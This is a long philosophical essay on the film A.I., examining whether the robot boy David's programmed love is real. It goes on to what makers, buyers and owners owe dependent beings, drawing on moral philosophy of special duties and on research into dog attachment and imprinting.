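Some critics think David's feeling for Monica isn't love. The reviewer for Decent Films (2001) says David would have been just as devoted to a stranger in the street who had read him the seven words. He argues that babies know their mother's voice and smell from birth and grow more attached as she looks after them, while David's attachment is only a programmed response to whoever says the words first. But he leaves open whether David is self-aware, and grants that if David has real feelings, his plight is almost as tragic as a real child's.

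The point about the stranger proves less than it seems to. If a hospital sends two newborns home with the wrong parents, each will come to love the family it lives with and would have loved the other family just as much, but nobody would call its love unreal. The stronger part of the objection is that, unlike David's, a baby's love responds to how people treat it. This makes David's love less admirable, but it also makes him worse off, because a neglected child might turn to an aunt or a teacher and he can't.

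Chattaway objects that David isn't free, and that real love involves selfless acts. No three-year-old chose to love her mother, and few are selfless, but we still think it is terrible for one to lose her mother. Kreider agrees that David's devotion is "fixed, helpless, and arbitrary", and even that this makes his heroism empty. But he concludes that someone did this to David to make him a better product. This seems the more sensible conclusion. If David can't help loving Monica, the people who arranged it are more responsible for what happens to him, and he suffers no less.

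The Bright Lights philosopher suggests that nobody can love without first being loved, so David's attachment is only a fixation until Monica returns it. On this account David is partly right about becoming real, because her love would have made him a real lover, though not a real boy. It would also mean that Cybertronics can't deliver what it advertises, since buyers would get a child's love only if they loved the robot first. The philosopher admits that he is stretching the evidence in the film. Even if he is right, people with a fixation also suffer when its object leaves, so his argument doesn't justify Monica in abandoning David.

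Roger Ebert gave the film three stars out of four in 2001 and four in 2011, but he did not become more sympathetic to David. By 2011 he had concluded that David feels nothing and only carries out his program, and that the film is about machines that can't do anything else. He found David calm among the copies in the storeroom. But David has just beaten one copy to pieces and is about to jump off the roof, which doesn't seem calm, although a program could no doubt produce that behaviour.

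Rosenbaum, who called the film a masterpiece on its release, asks whether David's love is genuine, programmed or some combination of the two, but doesn't answer. It could be both, since David could really feel a love he was programmed to have.

### What pleading can prove

Senses of Cinema mocks critics who couldn't feel for David because he is a robot, and asks whether a child should stop caring about Pinocchio because he is made of wood. This is a good defence of being moved by a film, but it wouldn't help anyone decide what to do with an actual robot. Gamez has the most careful argument on that question.

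Only consciousness matters to Gamez, and he argues that behaviour is a good guide to it in people but not in robots. We rightly judge from what other people do that they are conscious, because they are built as we are, but we can't be as sure about machines. The words "I am conscious" can come from a brain, a single line of code, or a chatbot trained on a vast quantity of text. Gamez thinks a system is intelligent if it behaves intelligently, whatever it is made of, but that consciousness depends on the physical material. When a computer models a population of rabbits, the number in its memory isn't furry and doesn't eat grass. Similarly, a computer that simulates a brain could produce everything David does without having his experiences.

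Gamez is right that David's pleading in the forest doesn't prove he is conscious. But Gamez also thinks simulated neurons are very unlikely to be conscious in the way a human brain is, and that view depends on a disputed premise. As he acknowledges, many researchers connect consciousness with patterns of computation or information. If they are right, an accurate enough simulation of a brain would have experiences, and the rabbits would be a poor comparison.

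Nobody in the film has the theory of consciousness that Gamez asks for, and Monica has to decide what to do that afternoon. A demolition crew that hears what may be a child's voice inside a building stops work without waiting for proof that it isn't a recording. The company knows that it tried to build a robot with real feelings, and it could keep the returned ones running at modest cost. The pleading is therefore a reason for caution, even if it is weak evidence of feeling.

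A theory of consciousness could establish that David can be wronged, but not who owes him what. Gamez writes that we would have to treat conscious robots in the same way as other conscious systems. That covers what everyone owes them but leaves out special duties. By reading the words to David, Monica may have greatly changed what she owes him, though her reading them would not affect any measurement of whether he was conscious.

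### One day with Monica

David ends up on the sea bed in front of a fairground statue of the Blue Fairy, begging it to make him real until the water freezes. Two thousand years later, humanity is extinct. Advanced robots dig him out, rebuild the Swintons' house, and tell him they can't make him a real boy. They can recreate Monica from the lock of hair Teddy has kept, but she will live for only one day. David insists. They play hide-and-seek and have a birthday party, and in the evening she tells him she loves him and always has.

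Whether David has got what he wanted depends on whether the woman he spends the last day with is Monica. Gamez thinks it is reasonably clear that the living Monica comes back, although Kubrick probably intended a dream. The Decent Films reviewer takes her for a clone with Monica's memories. Kreider thinks she is a fantasy made to order, and he notes that each pleasure of the day replaces something bad. For example, Monica had once shut David in a closet, and the only birthday party he had attended got him expelled from the family.

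The *Bright Lights* philosopher's argument about the copies of David extends naturally to Monica. If David's history makes him more than one of a series, hers makes her more than a body grown from a hair. Many philosophers would still count a woman as Monica if she had all of Monica's memories and carried on from where they stopped, but this woman doesn't carry on from there. The narrator remarks that all her problems seem to have gone from her mind, and that there is no Henry and no Martin. The Monica who had insisted that Martin wasn't dead would surely have woken up and asked where he was.

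I doubt that David's desire to be loved by Monica is satisfied. He thinks it is, or comes close to thinking so, and he is happier than he has ever been, which is worth having. A mother whose son has died at sea may be happy for years if a kind friend forges letters from him, and it would be cruel to sneer at her happiness, but her son is still dead. David is less deceived than she is, because the robots have told him how they will bring Monica back and how long she will last. They have also told him not to explain this to her, in case it frightens her.

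This last condition means that the day can't repair the wrong. An apology for abandoning David in the forest would have to come from someone who remembered it, and the day goes well only if nobody brings it up. The other people who owed him something died long ago, and the robots who arrange the reunion never harmed him, so the reunion is a gift, not amends. In the film, David gets someone very like the parent he wanted, but nobody ever takes responsibility for abandoning him. In Aldiss's sequels, Henry at least comes to the dump in person.

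David also doesn't seem to consider what the reunion does to the recreated Monica. If she is a person, the robots have made her to love one individual for a day, have kept her ignorant of her situation, and will let her die when he has had what he needed. Kreider remarks that they built her to reflect David's desire, just as Hobby built David to reflect hers. Perhaps she loses nothing, since her day is pleasant and the alternative was no day at all, but Hobby could have made the same excuse for David. Someone who mainly wanted Monica's life to go well might have hesitated to wake her in a world with no other human beings, but David, who wants her to love him, doesn't.

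David lies down beside Monica as she falls asleep. Critics disagree on whether he dies too. The Decent Films reviewer says he shuts himself down, and Rosenbaum assumes much the same, while Gamez thinks it more likely that he wakes up and goes on grieving. If he wakes, he will be among robots who have told him he is important to them and unique in all the world. They would probably look after him better than the Swintons did, for as long as he lasted, but he would still be asking them for Monica.

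## Why anyone has special duties to a dependant

Anyone who blames Monica for leaving David in the forest assumes that she owed him more than a hiker who found him there would have. Philosophers disagree about where such extra duties come from. They have mostly argued about babies, promises and accidents, not robots, but their disagreement matters for a being that one person makes and another takes home.

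The traditional view is that people take on special duties by choice, as they do when they sign a contract. In 1985 the political theorist Robert Goodin tried to replace this view in a book, *Protecting the Vulnerable*, and an article, *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*.

### Exposure to another person's choices

Goodin argued that special responsibilities come from the other party's vulnerability, whether or not anyone has agreed to them. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog post about Goodin's book, says roughly that we have special responsibilities to protect the interests of others to the extent that they depend on our choices or are specially vulnerable to them. The duty therefore varies in degree, and we owe the most to whoever stands to lose the most from our decisions.

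Babies fit the principle best. A newborn usually depends on its parents for food and can do nothing to protect itself from them. Goodin thinks a contract is a poor model for parents' duties. *Parental Responsibility*, on the same blog, explains that this is because people don't generally choose their children as they choose friends or business partners. The principle also covers strangers. *The Stranger Ethic* describes a case Goodin borrows from Richard Flathman, in which a badly injured man tells the only other person nearby to call an ambulance. She has a duty to call one whether or not she agrees to.

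One difficulty is that far more people are vulnerable to our choices than we have made commitments to. Goodin welcomes this. He holds that state welfare services are morally on a par with what we do for family and friends, and he extends the principle to foreigners, future generations, animals and natural environments. But a woman who looks after her sick friend usually thinks she owes it to her as a friend, not as the nearest vulnerable person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who write about special duties now agree with her that the relationship itself creates the duty.

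Another difficulty is that a duty of this kind can pass to someone else. If a doctor arrives to treat the injured man, the woman who called the ambulance can go home, which seems right. But suppose a father knows that his neighbours would take in his newborn son within the hour if he drove away. The baby then depends much less on his father's choices than most babies do, so on Goodin's principle the father seems to owe him less. Yet most people would think he owes his son what other fathers owe theirs.

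The trouble with Goodin's principle is that it assigns the duty to whoever is in a position to help. The encyclopedia points out that someone far away who could save a drowning swimmer by pressing a button would have the same duty as someone standing on the bank. Like the person in the bar who knows about the poison in a stranger's glass, Goodin's bystander has a duty that falls on her in particular, but only because of where she happens to be. The father's duty seems to depend at least partly on what he did.

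### Bringing a needy being into existence

On the causal account of parenthood, the father has a duty to the boy because he helped bring him into existence, and whoever causes a child to exist must see that it is adequately cared for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) traces versions of the account to 1988 and 1991. On David Archard's 2010 version, parents can meet the obligation by finding good adoptive parents.

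The causal account works best for an unplanned baby. The parents promised nothing, and a dozen other people in the street could feed the baby just as well, but it seems obvious that the parents should be the ones to make arrangements. On this account, they would have that duty even if they hadn't known that sex leads to pregnancy. It also explains why the father with kind neighbours still has a duty to his son, since their kindness doesn't change who made the boy.

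But a child has many causes, including the grandparents who kept asking when there would be a baby, the friend who introduced the couple, and the landlord who rented them a flat. Nobody thinks the landlord must help support the child. A harder case is Bruce, who stores some sperm before a risky medical treatment. The sperm bank mixes up its samples, and Bessie, a woman he has never met, uses his to have a child. The child wouldn't exist if Bruce hadn't stored his sperm, yet many people hesitate to call him its parent in any moral sense.

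A causal theorist therefore has to say which causes count. The natural way to exclude Bruce and the landlord is to consider what each person intended, or at least had reason to expect. Some writers have done this, but according to the encyclopedia it leads them back toward accounts of parenthood based on intention.

It is also unclear how much a person owes someone for having caused them to exist. One view is that parents have put the child in a needy position and must compensate by getting it out. They would then owe it food and medicine until adulthood, but perhaps no affection. Elizabeth Brake, a critic of the causal account, argues that this falls well short of what we expect of parents. Others think parents must also love the child and make it, in Kant's phrase, "content with his condition". For a robot, the first view would require keeping it in working order, and the second would require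 giving it a life it had reason to like.

### Leading someone to rely on you

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), his general account of right and wrong, T. M. Scanlon tries to explain why people must keep promises. He groups promising with other ways of leading people to expect things. Under one of his principles, if you lead someone to expect that you will do something, even through carelessness, and they will lose a good deal if you don't, you must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss.

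You needn't always do what other people expect of you. Suppose a woman usually drives her mother to the hospital, and her brother assumes she will do so on Friday. If she can't, she can call him in time for him to make other plans. Scanlon's Principle F sets a stricter rule for someone who deliberately assures another person who wants the assurance. If the woman had told her brother he could count on her, she would need his agreement to back out. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023), a set of course notes, distinguishes Principle F in this way from Scanlon's other principles, under which a warning can be enough.

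The notes also describe Scanlon's case of the guilty secret. At a man's request, you promise not to tell a story that would embarrass him. He would have behaved the same way if you hadn't promised, so he has lost nothing by relying on you. But you would still wrong him by breaking the promise. Scanlon concludes that people value assurance in itself.

This case is also a problem for Goodin. *Promises and Contracts* reports that he thinks promises matter because other people base their plans on them. The man with the secret has made no plans based on your promise, and he was just as vulnerable to your gossip before you promised as afterwards. Goodin could reply that the promise also makes the man vulnerable to betrayal. But telling the story would betray him only if you already owed him your silence, and his vulnerability was supposed to explain why you owe it.

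Scanlon's principles help explain what someone owes a dependant they have gradually come to look after. Suppose a man takes in his orphaned nephew for the summer, and the boy is still there six years later. The man didn't cause the boy to exist and never promised to keep him. But the boy has stopped looking for another home because he seems to have one, and other relatives have stopped offering. The uncle can't simply disappear, and giving a week's notice wouldn't discharge his duty either, since a ten-year-old can do very little with the warning. To prevent the loss, the uncle would have to stay or find someone else to look after the boy.

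Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace argue that Scanlon's account is circular as an explanation of promises. A friend who lends you money feels assured because she thinks your promise obliges you to repay her, but on Scanlon's account the promise obliges you because she feels assured. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against this charge but argues that his account wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises. One such person might be a man who has broken his word so often that nobody believes him. He can't give anyone an assurance, but he surely ought to do what he has promised.

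A similar problem is more serious when the person needs care. A newborn baby expects nothing of anyone. A child who has passed through eight foster homes may have learned to expect nothing either, and a ninth family could then send her away without disappointing any expectation. If duties to dependants came only from expectations, the people who had been let down most often would have the weakest claims. Scanlon wasn't offering a theory of child care, but these cases show that expectation can't be the only source of such duties.

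### Taking on the role

Some philosophers hold the traditional voluntarist view that only people who accept the role of parent have a parent's duties. Onora O'Neill defended a version of it in 1979, and Brake developed it in papers from 2005 and 2010.

An example in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* shows why someone might think that people have special duties only if they accept them. Your neighbours start a reading group and announce that everyone who lives nearby is a member and must attend a certain number of meetings a year. Even though the group is good and you would enjoy it, you have no duty to attend just because your neighbours declared you a member. A parent's duties are far heavier, and they seem to be partly a matter of convention, since they vary from one society to another. Brake argues that it would be unfair for people to acquire such extensive duties without accepting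 them.

Adoption is the best case for the voluntarist. *Voluntarism and Adoption*, a philosophy thesis, uses it as the model for how parental obligations arise in general. A woman who adopts a boy had no part in causing him to exist, and several other families may have wanted him. But once she has adopted him, she owes him what any mother owes her son. People can also take on the role gradually. A man may move in with a woman who has a small daughter, start collecting the girl from school, sit up with her when she is ill, and after some years be her father.

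The account works less well for people who don't want the role. The encyclopedia describes a couple who conceive by accident and decide to give the baby up for adoption. Fifteen minutes after the birth, they change their minds and keep it. If parenthood depends on accepting the role, for those fifteen minutes they are no more the baby's parents than anyone else, which is hard to believe.

One defence of abortion holds that a woman who used contraception isn't morally responsible for the fetus. According to *procreative ethics*, Brake's guide to her own work, she asks in her 2005 paper whether the same reasoning applies to a man who took precautions and still fathered a child. If it does, he may have no special duty to support the child. A voluntarist can say he must still do what any adult must do for a baby in danger, but that would be little comfort to the mother. Someone could reply that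 by having sex he accepted the risk of a child, and the duties with it. Then the voluntarist and the causal theorist would be saying nearly the same thing.

The main objection to voluntarism about duties to dependants is that it gives a child a claim only if an adult has agreed to it. The adults most likely to refuse are the ones from whom the child most needs protection.

### What creators owe to artificial beings

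In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) imagine a machine that can reason as people do and has a human capacity for joy and suffering. They argue that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, the two must differ in some relevant way. They think only psychological and social differences can be directly relevant, so it doesn't matter in itself whether a being is made of flesh or silicon. They conclude that a machine could deserve the same consideration as we do, because it could be like us in every relevant way.

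Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that the people who created such a being would owe it more than they owe human strangers. By deliberately creating it, its makers enter a relationship with it and become responsible for its welfare. They must support it, or at least send it out into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. They will usually also have chosen some of its features, perhaps including how happy it is by default, and they ought not to choose features that doom it to pointless misery. Schwitzgebel and Garza later developed this concern into policies for designing such machines.

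The causal account bases special duties on having caused the dependant to exist, but a robot's maker also chooses its features. A mother causes her son to exist but has very little say in whether he turns out cheerful. An engineer who sets a robot's mood to gloomy can't blame its nature, because she decided its nature. She therefore seems to bear more responsibility than the mother does.

Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the creator to an employer, a parent and a god. An employer is a fair model only if the machine can look after itself and enters the relationship willingly. A parent is closer if the machine couldn't survive without support and its creator shapes it as it grows. A god is the model for someone who runs a simulated world with conscious inhabitants and can alter their minds, send them disasters, and undo the past by restoring a saved copy. They don't say that any of the three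 fits exactly.

The philosopher Samir Chopra found it natural that creators should have special duties to the beings they create. In *Schwitzgebel On Our Moral Duties To Artificial Intelligences* (2015), he writes that we are "somehow" responsible for these beings because we have built, programmed and trained them. The vague "somehow" is fair, because building a being, controlling it and agreeing to look after it are different things, and one person may build it while another agrees to look after it.

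### The debt of existence

An obvious reply is that the dependant is the one who owes something to its maker. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot with a mind like ours that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, the owner who built it decides he would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot protests that he can't kill it for the sake of a magazine. He answers that it owes him its life, that it has had two good years, and that he would never have built it if he had known he would have to pay for ever.

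Some people defend eating meat from well-kept animals by pointing out that a steer may have a pleasant life and would never have existed if the rancher hadn't meant to kill it. On the whole, they argue, it has no grounds for complaint. Schwitzgebel and Garza aren't sure whether this argument works for steers, but they reject it as a defense of discarding a robot. In their example, Ana and Vijay have a son who lives happily until his ninth birthday, when they decide they would rather spend their money on a boat. They can't easily find anyone else to look after him, so they kill him painlessly, and explain that they wouldn't have had him if they had known they would be paying until he was eighteen. Nobody would accept this justification. The boy may owe his existence to his parents, but that doesn't give them the right to kill him.

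The story answers the objection, but it is weaker evidence that creators have *extra* duties, because it would be just as wrong for a stranger to kill the boy to buy a boat. A better test is who must pay for his upkeep. If the neighbours buy a boat instead of supporting Ana and Vijay's son, hardly anyone will blame them, but if Ana and Vijay stop feeding him to buy one, everyone will. Similarly, a man across the road who declines to pay the robot's $10 a month has done nothing very bad, but its maker would do something very bad by declining.

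The objection may get some of its appeal from a puzzle about creating people. If a woman knowingly conceives a child who will have a serious disability but a life worth living, it is hard to say how she has harmed the child, who would otherwise not have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. But it arises only for the decision to create. By the time the robot's owner is looking at magazines, the robot already exists, and what he does next could make things better or worse for it.

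Schwitzgebel (2015), in *Our Moral Duties to Artificial Intelligences*, imagines making a heaven and a hell for artificial beings and moving them between the two. When one of them, Job, complains about being tortured, the maker replies that Job's pleasures in heaven make his life worth living overall, and that he might not have created anyone if he couldn't use the torture chamber. Even if that second claim is true, it only describes what the maker wanted. A father who had a son solely to beat him couldn't defend himself this way, and his motive would make most of us think worse of him.

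The objection is even less plausible coming from a buyer. The robot doesn't owe its existence to the family that took it home, except in the weak sense that factories make robots because people buy them.

### Makers and buyers

Schwitzgebel and Garza say that people who buy and launch an artificial being, or adopt one from someone else, take on burdens similar to its maker's. They say owning it wouldn't reduce what it is owed, and compare the contrary view to a defence of slavery. In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) extend the argument to artificial life of all kinds, including simulated organisms and robots made partly of living cells. They think that if such a thing matters morally for its own sake, its designers, creators, owners and caretakers plausibly have special duties to it.

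Witkowski and Schwitzgebel keep the earlier comparisons and add the owner of a pet, who is a good model for a buyer because he usually didn't make the animal. Like a parent, he has voluntarily created a situation in which another being depends on him. Friends, lovers and employees usually know what they are agreeing to, but a child, a pet or an artificial being has had no chance to refuse. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel expect that the duties would still differ from those in any familiar relationship, and would depend on how a particular being came to exist. They draw partly on Goodin, the causal account and voluntarism, which is sensible if they only want to show that special duties exist. This is less helpful for dividing those duties when a maker and a buyer each think the other should pay.

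Goodin's principle would mostly bind the buyer, since a robot that lives in someone's house depends on that person day to day. It would also bind a maker who kept some power over the robot, for example by being the only one able to repair it. Cybertronics kept a great deal of power through its rule of destroying returned child robots.

On the causal account, the duty falls on the maker, though in a large firm it isn't clear who that is. The inventor, the engineers, the investors and the wiring supplier all helped to bring the robot into existence, but the supplier seems no more responsible than the landlord. A buyer who takes a finished robot off a shelf didn't cause it to exist, but one who orders a robot to his own specification is more like a couple who arrange for a surrogate mother to bear them a child, and he would share the maker's duty. Someone who switches a robot on for the first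 time would perhaps share it too, if no conscious being existed there until he did.

Scanlon's principles would bind whoever led the robot to expect something. This will often be the buyer, who tells the robot that this is its home now, but it could also be a firm that assures its robots that a family will keep them. On the voluntarist account, the buyer is bound if he knew what he was taking on. A. John Simmons holds that we can treat someone's conduct as consent only if the person knows that consent is in question and could refuse without undue hardship. A buyer who thought the robot was a clever toy might not meet the first condition. The manufacturer could say that it had agreed only to deliver goods. If both excuses held, nobody would have a special duty to the robot on the voluntarist account, which is a good reason not to rely on that account alone.

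Nobody has to choose just one of these accounts. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* mentions the possibility that any of several relations is enough to make someone a parent, though it says philosophers haven't yet worked this out in depth. If something similar is true of robots, a maker and a buyer can both have special duties to the same robot, and a sale needn't end the maker's. On Archard's version of the causal account, a manufacturer might meet its obligation for years by choosing its customers carefully. But if a customer abandoned the robot, the manufacturer would seem to be responsible for finding someone else to care for it.

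## Dogs, bred to attach themselves to people

People have never had to decide what they owe a robot like David, but they have long lived with an animal that wants their company. *The Indispensable Dog* (Wynne, 2021) describes how dogs arose from wolves more than 15,000 years ago, before people domesticated any other animal or plant. Nearly all dogs now depend on people for food, whether from a bowl or a rubbish heap.

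Living with people doesn't by itself make an animal attached to them. *Pigs are social but only dogs are attached*, a study from the Hungarian university ELTE, compared family dogs with companion pigs and found that only the dogs behaved toward their owners in the way psychologists call attachment. The researchers attribute this to dogs having been selected to depend on humans and work closely with them. The evidence on wolves is mixed. One team found no attachment in hand-reared wolves at sixteen weeks, while others found it in younger pups and in adults. Breeding may have made dogs quicker and readier to attach themselves to people without creating the ability.

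A dog is still not much like David. Hobby decided what David would feel and could have decided otherwise, whereas hundreds of generations of people shaped the dog, mostly without a plan. Some of the change may have happened without breeders. Wynne points out that an animal feeding on human refuse does better if it doesn't bolt whenever someone comes near. Observers found that wolves scavenging in Scandinavia fled when a person was about 200 metres away, but dogs around Ethiopian villages fled only at about five metres.

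Breeding also doesn't determine whom a dog bonds with. A puppy is ready to bond with whoever is there in its first months, human or not. Farmers who want a dog to guard sheep raise it among them, and it treats the sheep as its companions for life.

### A dog in a strange room

In the 1960s the psychologist Mary Ainsworth devised the Strange Situation, a test of young children's attachment. A mother and child go into an unfamiliar room, a stranger joins them, and the mother leaves and comes back. Observers watch whether the child explores more confidently while the mother is there, which psychologists call using her as a secure base, and how the child greets her when she returns.

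*Attachment behavior in dogs (Canis familiaris)* (Topál, Miklósi and colleagues, 1998) reports a version of Ainsworth's Strange Situation Test with 51 dogs and their owners. The researchers concluded that adult dogs are attached to their owners. The dogs' behavior varied a good deal, but sex, age, breed and living conditions made no difference to most of the measures.

The test's fixed order of episodes makes it hard to tell whether dogs use their owners as a secure base. A dog that explores less after its owner leaves may simply have finished sniffing the room. In *Is the dog-human relationship an attachment bond?* (2003), Prato-Previde, Custance and colleagues saw dogs scratch at the door their owners had left by, watch the empty chair, and spend longer with the owner's clothes than with the stranger's. Because of the fixed order, they did not call these results conclusive. Custance and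 R. Palmer varied the order in a 2008 experiment and found that owners do give dogs a secure base.

All this concerns the desire to be near someone. Scratching at a door shows that a dog wants its owner back, but not whether it also wants its owner to love it, as David wants Monica to love him.

### Thirty minutes with a stranger

The more important finding for anyone who has to part with a dog is how quickly it can form a new bond. In *Attachment Behavior of Adult Dogs (Canis familiaris) Living at Rescue Centers*, Gácsi, Topál and colleagues (2001) studied 60 dogs, aged one to eight, at two Hungarian rescue centres. The dogs lived in large yards in packs of 30 to 100 and saw only the caretaker who fed them and cleaned up. On three consecutive days, a woman they had never met spent ten minutes a day alone with each of 40 dogs, talking to it, stroking it, walking it or playing. The other 20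 got no such attention. All the dogs then went through the Strange Situation, with this woman playing the owner for the first group and a stranger doing so for the second.

The dogs that had spent half an hour with a handler stood at the door less while she was in the room and tried harder to greet her when she came in. They also spent less time in contact with the stranger and were less inclined to follow her out. They weren't afraid of the stranger, since every dog approached her at some point. The researchers concluded that the handled dogs met the usual criteria for attachment.

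The experiment shows that adult dogs can form new attachments, which many people had doubted. The accepted advice was to get a puppy by the age of twelve to fifteen weeks or expect no bond. The experiment doesn't show that a dog gets over losing an owner in three days. Gácsi and colleagues say they don't know how the new bond compares with a family dog's bond to its owner, and they suspect that the dogs attached themselves so fast because they had been deprived of human company. The handled dogs also played and explored no more with the handler than the other dogs did with the woman in her role. The centres knew almost nothing about the dogs' pasts, so some of them may never have had an owner to lose.

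### Dogs that have changed hands

A guide dog lives first with a volunteer who raises it, then with a trainer, then with a blind owner. In *Development of the attachment bond in guide dogs*, Valsecchi, Prato Previde and colleagues (2010) tested the same 17 dogs with all three. The dogs made little distinction between a stranger and either of their first two carers, but they clearly distinguished a stranger from the blind owner after working with the owner for more than a year. They may have held back from the earlier carers, who were bound to leave, or their upbringing may have made them comfortable with everybody. In either case, two separations did not prevent them from bonding with a third person.

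Cimarelli, Schindlbauer and colleagues (2021), in *Secure base effect in former shelter dogs and other family dogs*, compared 24 dogs adopted from shelters with 24 that had lived with one owner since they were puppies. They gave each dog a toy stuffed with sausage and timed how long the dog worked at it with its owner in the room and with a stranger there instead. Both groups worked longer with their owners, and the owner's presence made about as much difference to the shelter dogs as to the others. In a second experiment, 24 other dogs worked no longer with a stranger than alone. The shelter dogs in the first experiment worked at the toy less overall and spent longer at the door, so they seem to have been more anxious in general. Abandonment, the shelter or earlier mistreatment could have made them anxious, or they could have been given up because they were anxious.

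Cimarelli and colleagues also mention earlier work in which rehomed dogs showed much the same attachment to the new carer as to the old one. Shelters are harder on dogs than a move between homes. Thielke and Udell (2019), in *Characterizing Human–Dog Attachment Relationships in Foster and Shelter Environments*, classed 12 of 21 foster dogs as securely attached to the volunteers looking after them, but only 12 of 31 shelter dogs. With so few dogs, that gap could be chance, though the shelter figure was clearly lower than that for pets in earlier research. Some of the dogs were indiscriminately friendly and hardly preferred the person they knew, as happens with some children from institutions. A family might mistake this friendliness for a sign that the dog had settled in.

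Calm behaviour can mislead in the same way. Fallani, Prato Previde and Valsecchi (2007), in *Behavioral and physiological responses of guide dogs*, found that guide dogs separated from their blind owners behaved with restraint while their hearts reacted more strongly. A dog that doesn't look up when its owner leaves may still be upset.

A few dogs seem never to move on. Hachikō, a Japanese Akita, used to meet his owner at a Tokyo station, and he kept going there for almost ten years after the man died in 1925. He is famous partly because most dogs don't do this. People at the station fed him, which may be partly why he kept going.

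### Whether imprinting can be undone

In the film, reading David seven words fixes his love. The film calls this imprinting, a term from the study of birds. In 1910 Oskar Heinroth described newly hatched geese attaching themselves to people, and in the 1930s Konrad Lorenz, who gave it that name, made it famous with goslings that followed him as if he were their mother. Lorenz thought it happened only during a short period early in life and couldn't be reversed, and the film borrows this account.

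Later experiments showed that imprinting was less permanent than Lorenz had claimed. In the late 1960s Eric Salzen and Cornelius Meyer kept newly hatched chicks with one coloured object until they preferred it, then replaced it with another, which the chicks came to prefer. But in 1981 Jeremy Cherfas and A. Scott found that chicks whose preference had switched could go back to the first object after a time alone, so it seems the first attachment had not been erased.

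Imprinting also affects which species a bird courts as an adult, and this preference is harder to change. Klaus Immelmann had Bengalese finches raise young zebra finch males, then kept the males with their own species, where many of them bred. Given a choice years later, they still tended to court Bengalese females. But because the preference is for a species, such a finch can be content with any of many partners, and its keeper can find it another one. David loves Monica in particular, so another mother could not replace her.

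The film's version of imprinting is harsher than anything Lorenz's birds went through, because it applies the permanence he claimed for imprinting to a bond with one individual. Imprinting did not evolve this way because a gosling that could never change its attachment would have little chance of surviving if it followed the wrong thing on its first day.

### What taking a dog in commits you to

Keith Burgess-Jackson, in "Doing Right by Our Animal Companions" (1998), complained that philosophers had written a great deal about what people owe animals in general and very little about what they owe their own pets. A father has duties to his daughter that he doesn't have to every girl in the country, and Burgess-Jackson argues that someone who takes in a dog likewise acquires duties to that dog. By bringing it into her home, she cuts it off from other ways of getting what it needs. It can't hunt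 or scavenge in her house, and no one else will feed it because everyone assumes that she does.

This explains why ignoring a hungry stray is less bad than ignoring a hungry dog in your own kitchen. A dog that a shelter was about to put down is a harder case, because its new owner took no good alternative away from it. On a strict reading, he would owe it less than if he had outbid another family for it, which can't be right. The best answer is to consider the dog's position now, not on the day he collected it. Whatever would have happened to the dog without him, he now keeps it behind a closed door, where others can't help it.

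If an owner has a duty to her dog because she closed off its other chances, then finding it another good home should largely meet that duty, since this gives back what she took. Leaving the dog tied to a fence doesn't give that back, because several years of living with her have made it less able to fend for itself than when she got it.

### Who inherits the duty

Clare Palmer opens *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010) by comparing thousands of wildebeest that drowned crossing a river in Kenya with neglected horses that starved on an English farm. The public was outraged about the horses, but hardly anyone thought that the people watching the wildebeest should have pulled them out. Both groups could presumably suffer equally, so their capacities can't explain the different reactions. Palmer's explanation is that people had made the horses dependent. In her view, we must not harm wild animals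 but generally needn't help them, while we must help animals that we have made unable to manage alone. People can make animals dependent by fencing them in or by breeding them to have a nature unsuited to living without people.

Goodin argues that duties arise from vulnerability, so on his account the bystanders need to ask only who could save the wildebeest. Palmer also asks how the animals came to need saving. Her account therefore fits engineered attachment better, but it is harder to apply to dogs, because the people who first made them dependent died thousands of years ago. If only those people had the duty, no one would have it today.

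Responsibility for a particular dog usually falls on the breeder, who arranged for it to exist, and the buyer, who took it on knowing what dogs are like. It is harder to say whether a passer-by who has never owned an animal has any responsibility for a litter of puppies they find dumped in a bin. Palmer thinks people can share responsibility for dependent animals they did not create if they belong to a society that keeps pets and they benefit from the practice.

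The passer-by might reply that he gets no benefit from pets. It does seem unfair to hold him responsible for a practice he never joined and doesn't enjoy. He should still ring a rescue centre, because the animals he has found are helpless and he need only make a phone call, but he would have the same reason if they were fox cubs. Palmer's point is more convincing about who should pay for the rescue centre. People who buy puppies keep breeders in business, and breeders produce some dogs that nobody will want. It would be fairer to ask buyers to pay toward shelters, for example through a levy on each sale, than to ask whoever happens to walk past the bin.

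### Whether to have dogs at all

Gary Francione, an American legal scholar, thinks the discussion should start earlier, with whether to breed pets at all. Pets are property, and their owners decide when they eat, when they go out and whether they see a vet. In a 2016 essay, he and Anna Charlton argue that we should care for the domesticated animals that already exist but stop bringing more into the world. They live with rescued dogs and plainly adore them, but they write that if only two dogs remained on earth, they wouldn't let the dogs breed to keep people supplied with pets.

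Francione is right that a kind owner doesn't solve the problem of ownership, since the dog may legally pass to an unkind one. It is less clear that dependence is bad in itself. Small children and many people at the end of their lives depend on others for all the same things, and we don't conclude that such lives would be better not lived. Dependence is dangerous when the person relied on can walk away. Better law could reduce that danger, for instance by treating an owner who gives up a dog more as a guardian than as someone disposing of property.

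His proposal would also affect many dogs that aren't pets. Wynne estimates that there are around 800 million dogs in the world and says that most live on food people have thrown away. Many have no owner who could neglect them. Ending the species' dependence on people would mean catching and sterilising animals that are managing by their own standards, which would be an odd thing to do for their sake.

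Francione's argument is strongest against breeding that makes dogs needier than they have to be. If a breeder found that puppies that panic when left alone sell better because buyers find the panic flattering, she shouldn't breed them, even if she promised to choose the buyers carefully. But his rule about breeding doesn't help the owner of a puppy already sold. Francione agrees with almost everybody else that such a puppy needs looking after.

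### Handing a dog on

Suppose a widow has to move into a care home that doesn't take dogs. Her sister has walked the dog every day for a year and is glad to have it. The widow brings over the dog's bed, tells her sister about its bad hip, and visits on Sundays. The dog mopes for a while and then starts waiting at the window for the sister. The widow hasn't abandoned the dog. She has done nearly everything she owed it, and her remaining duties are mostly to take an interest in it and to step in if her sister falls ill.

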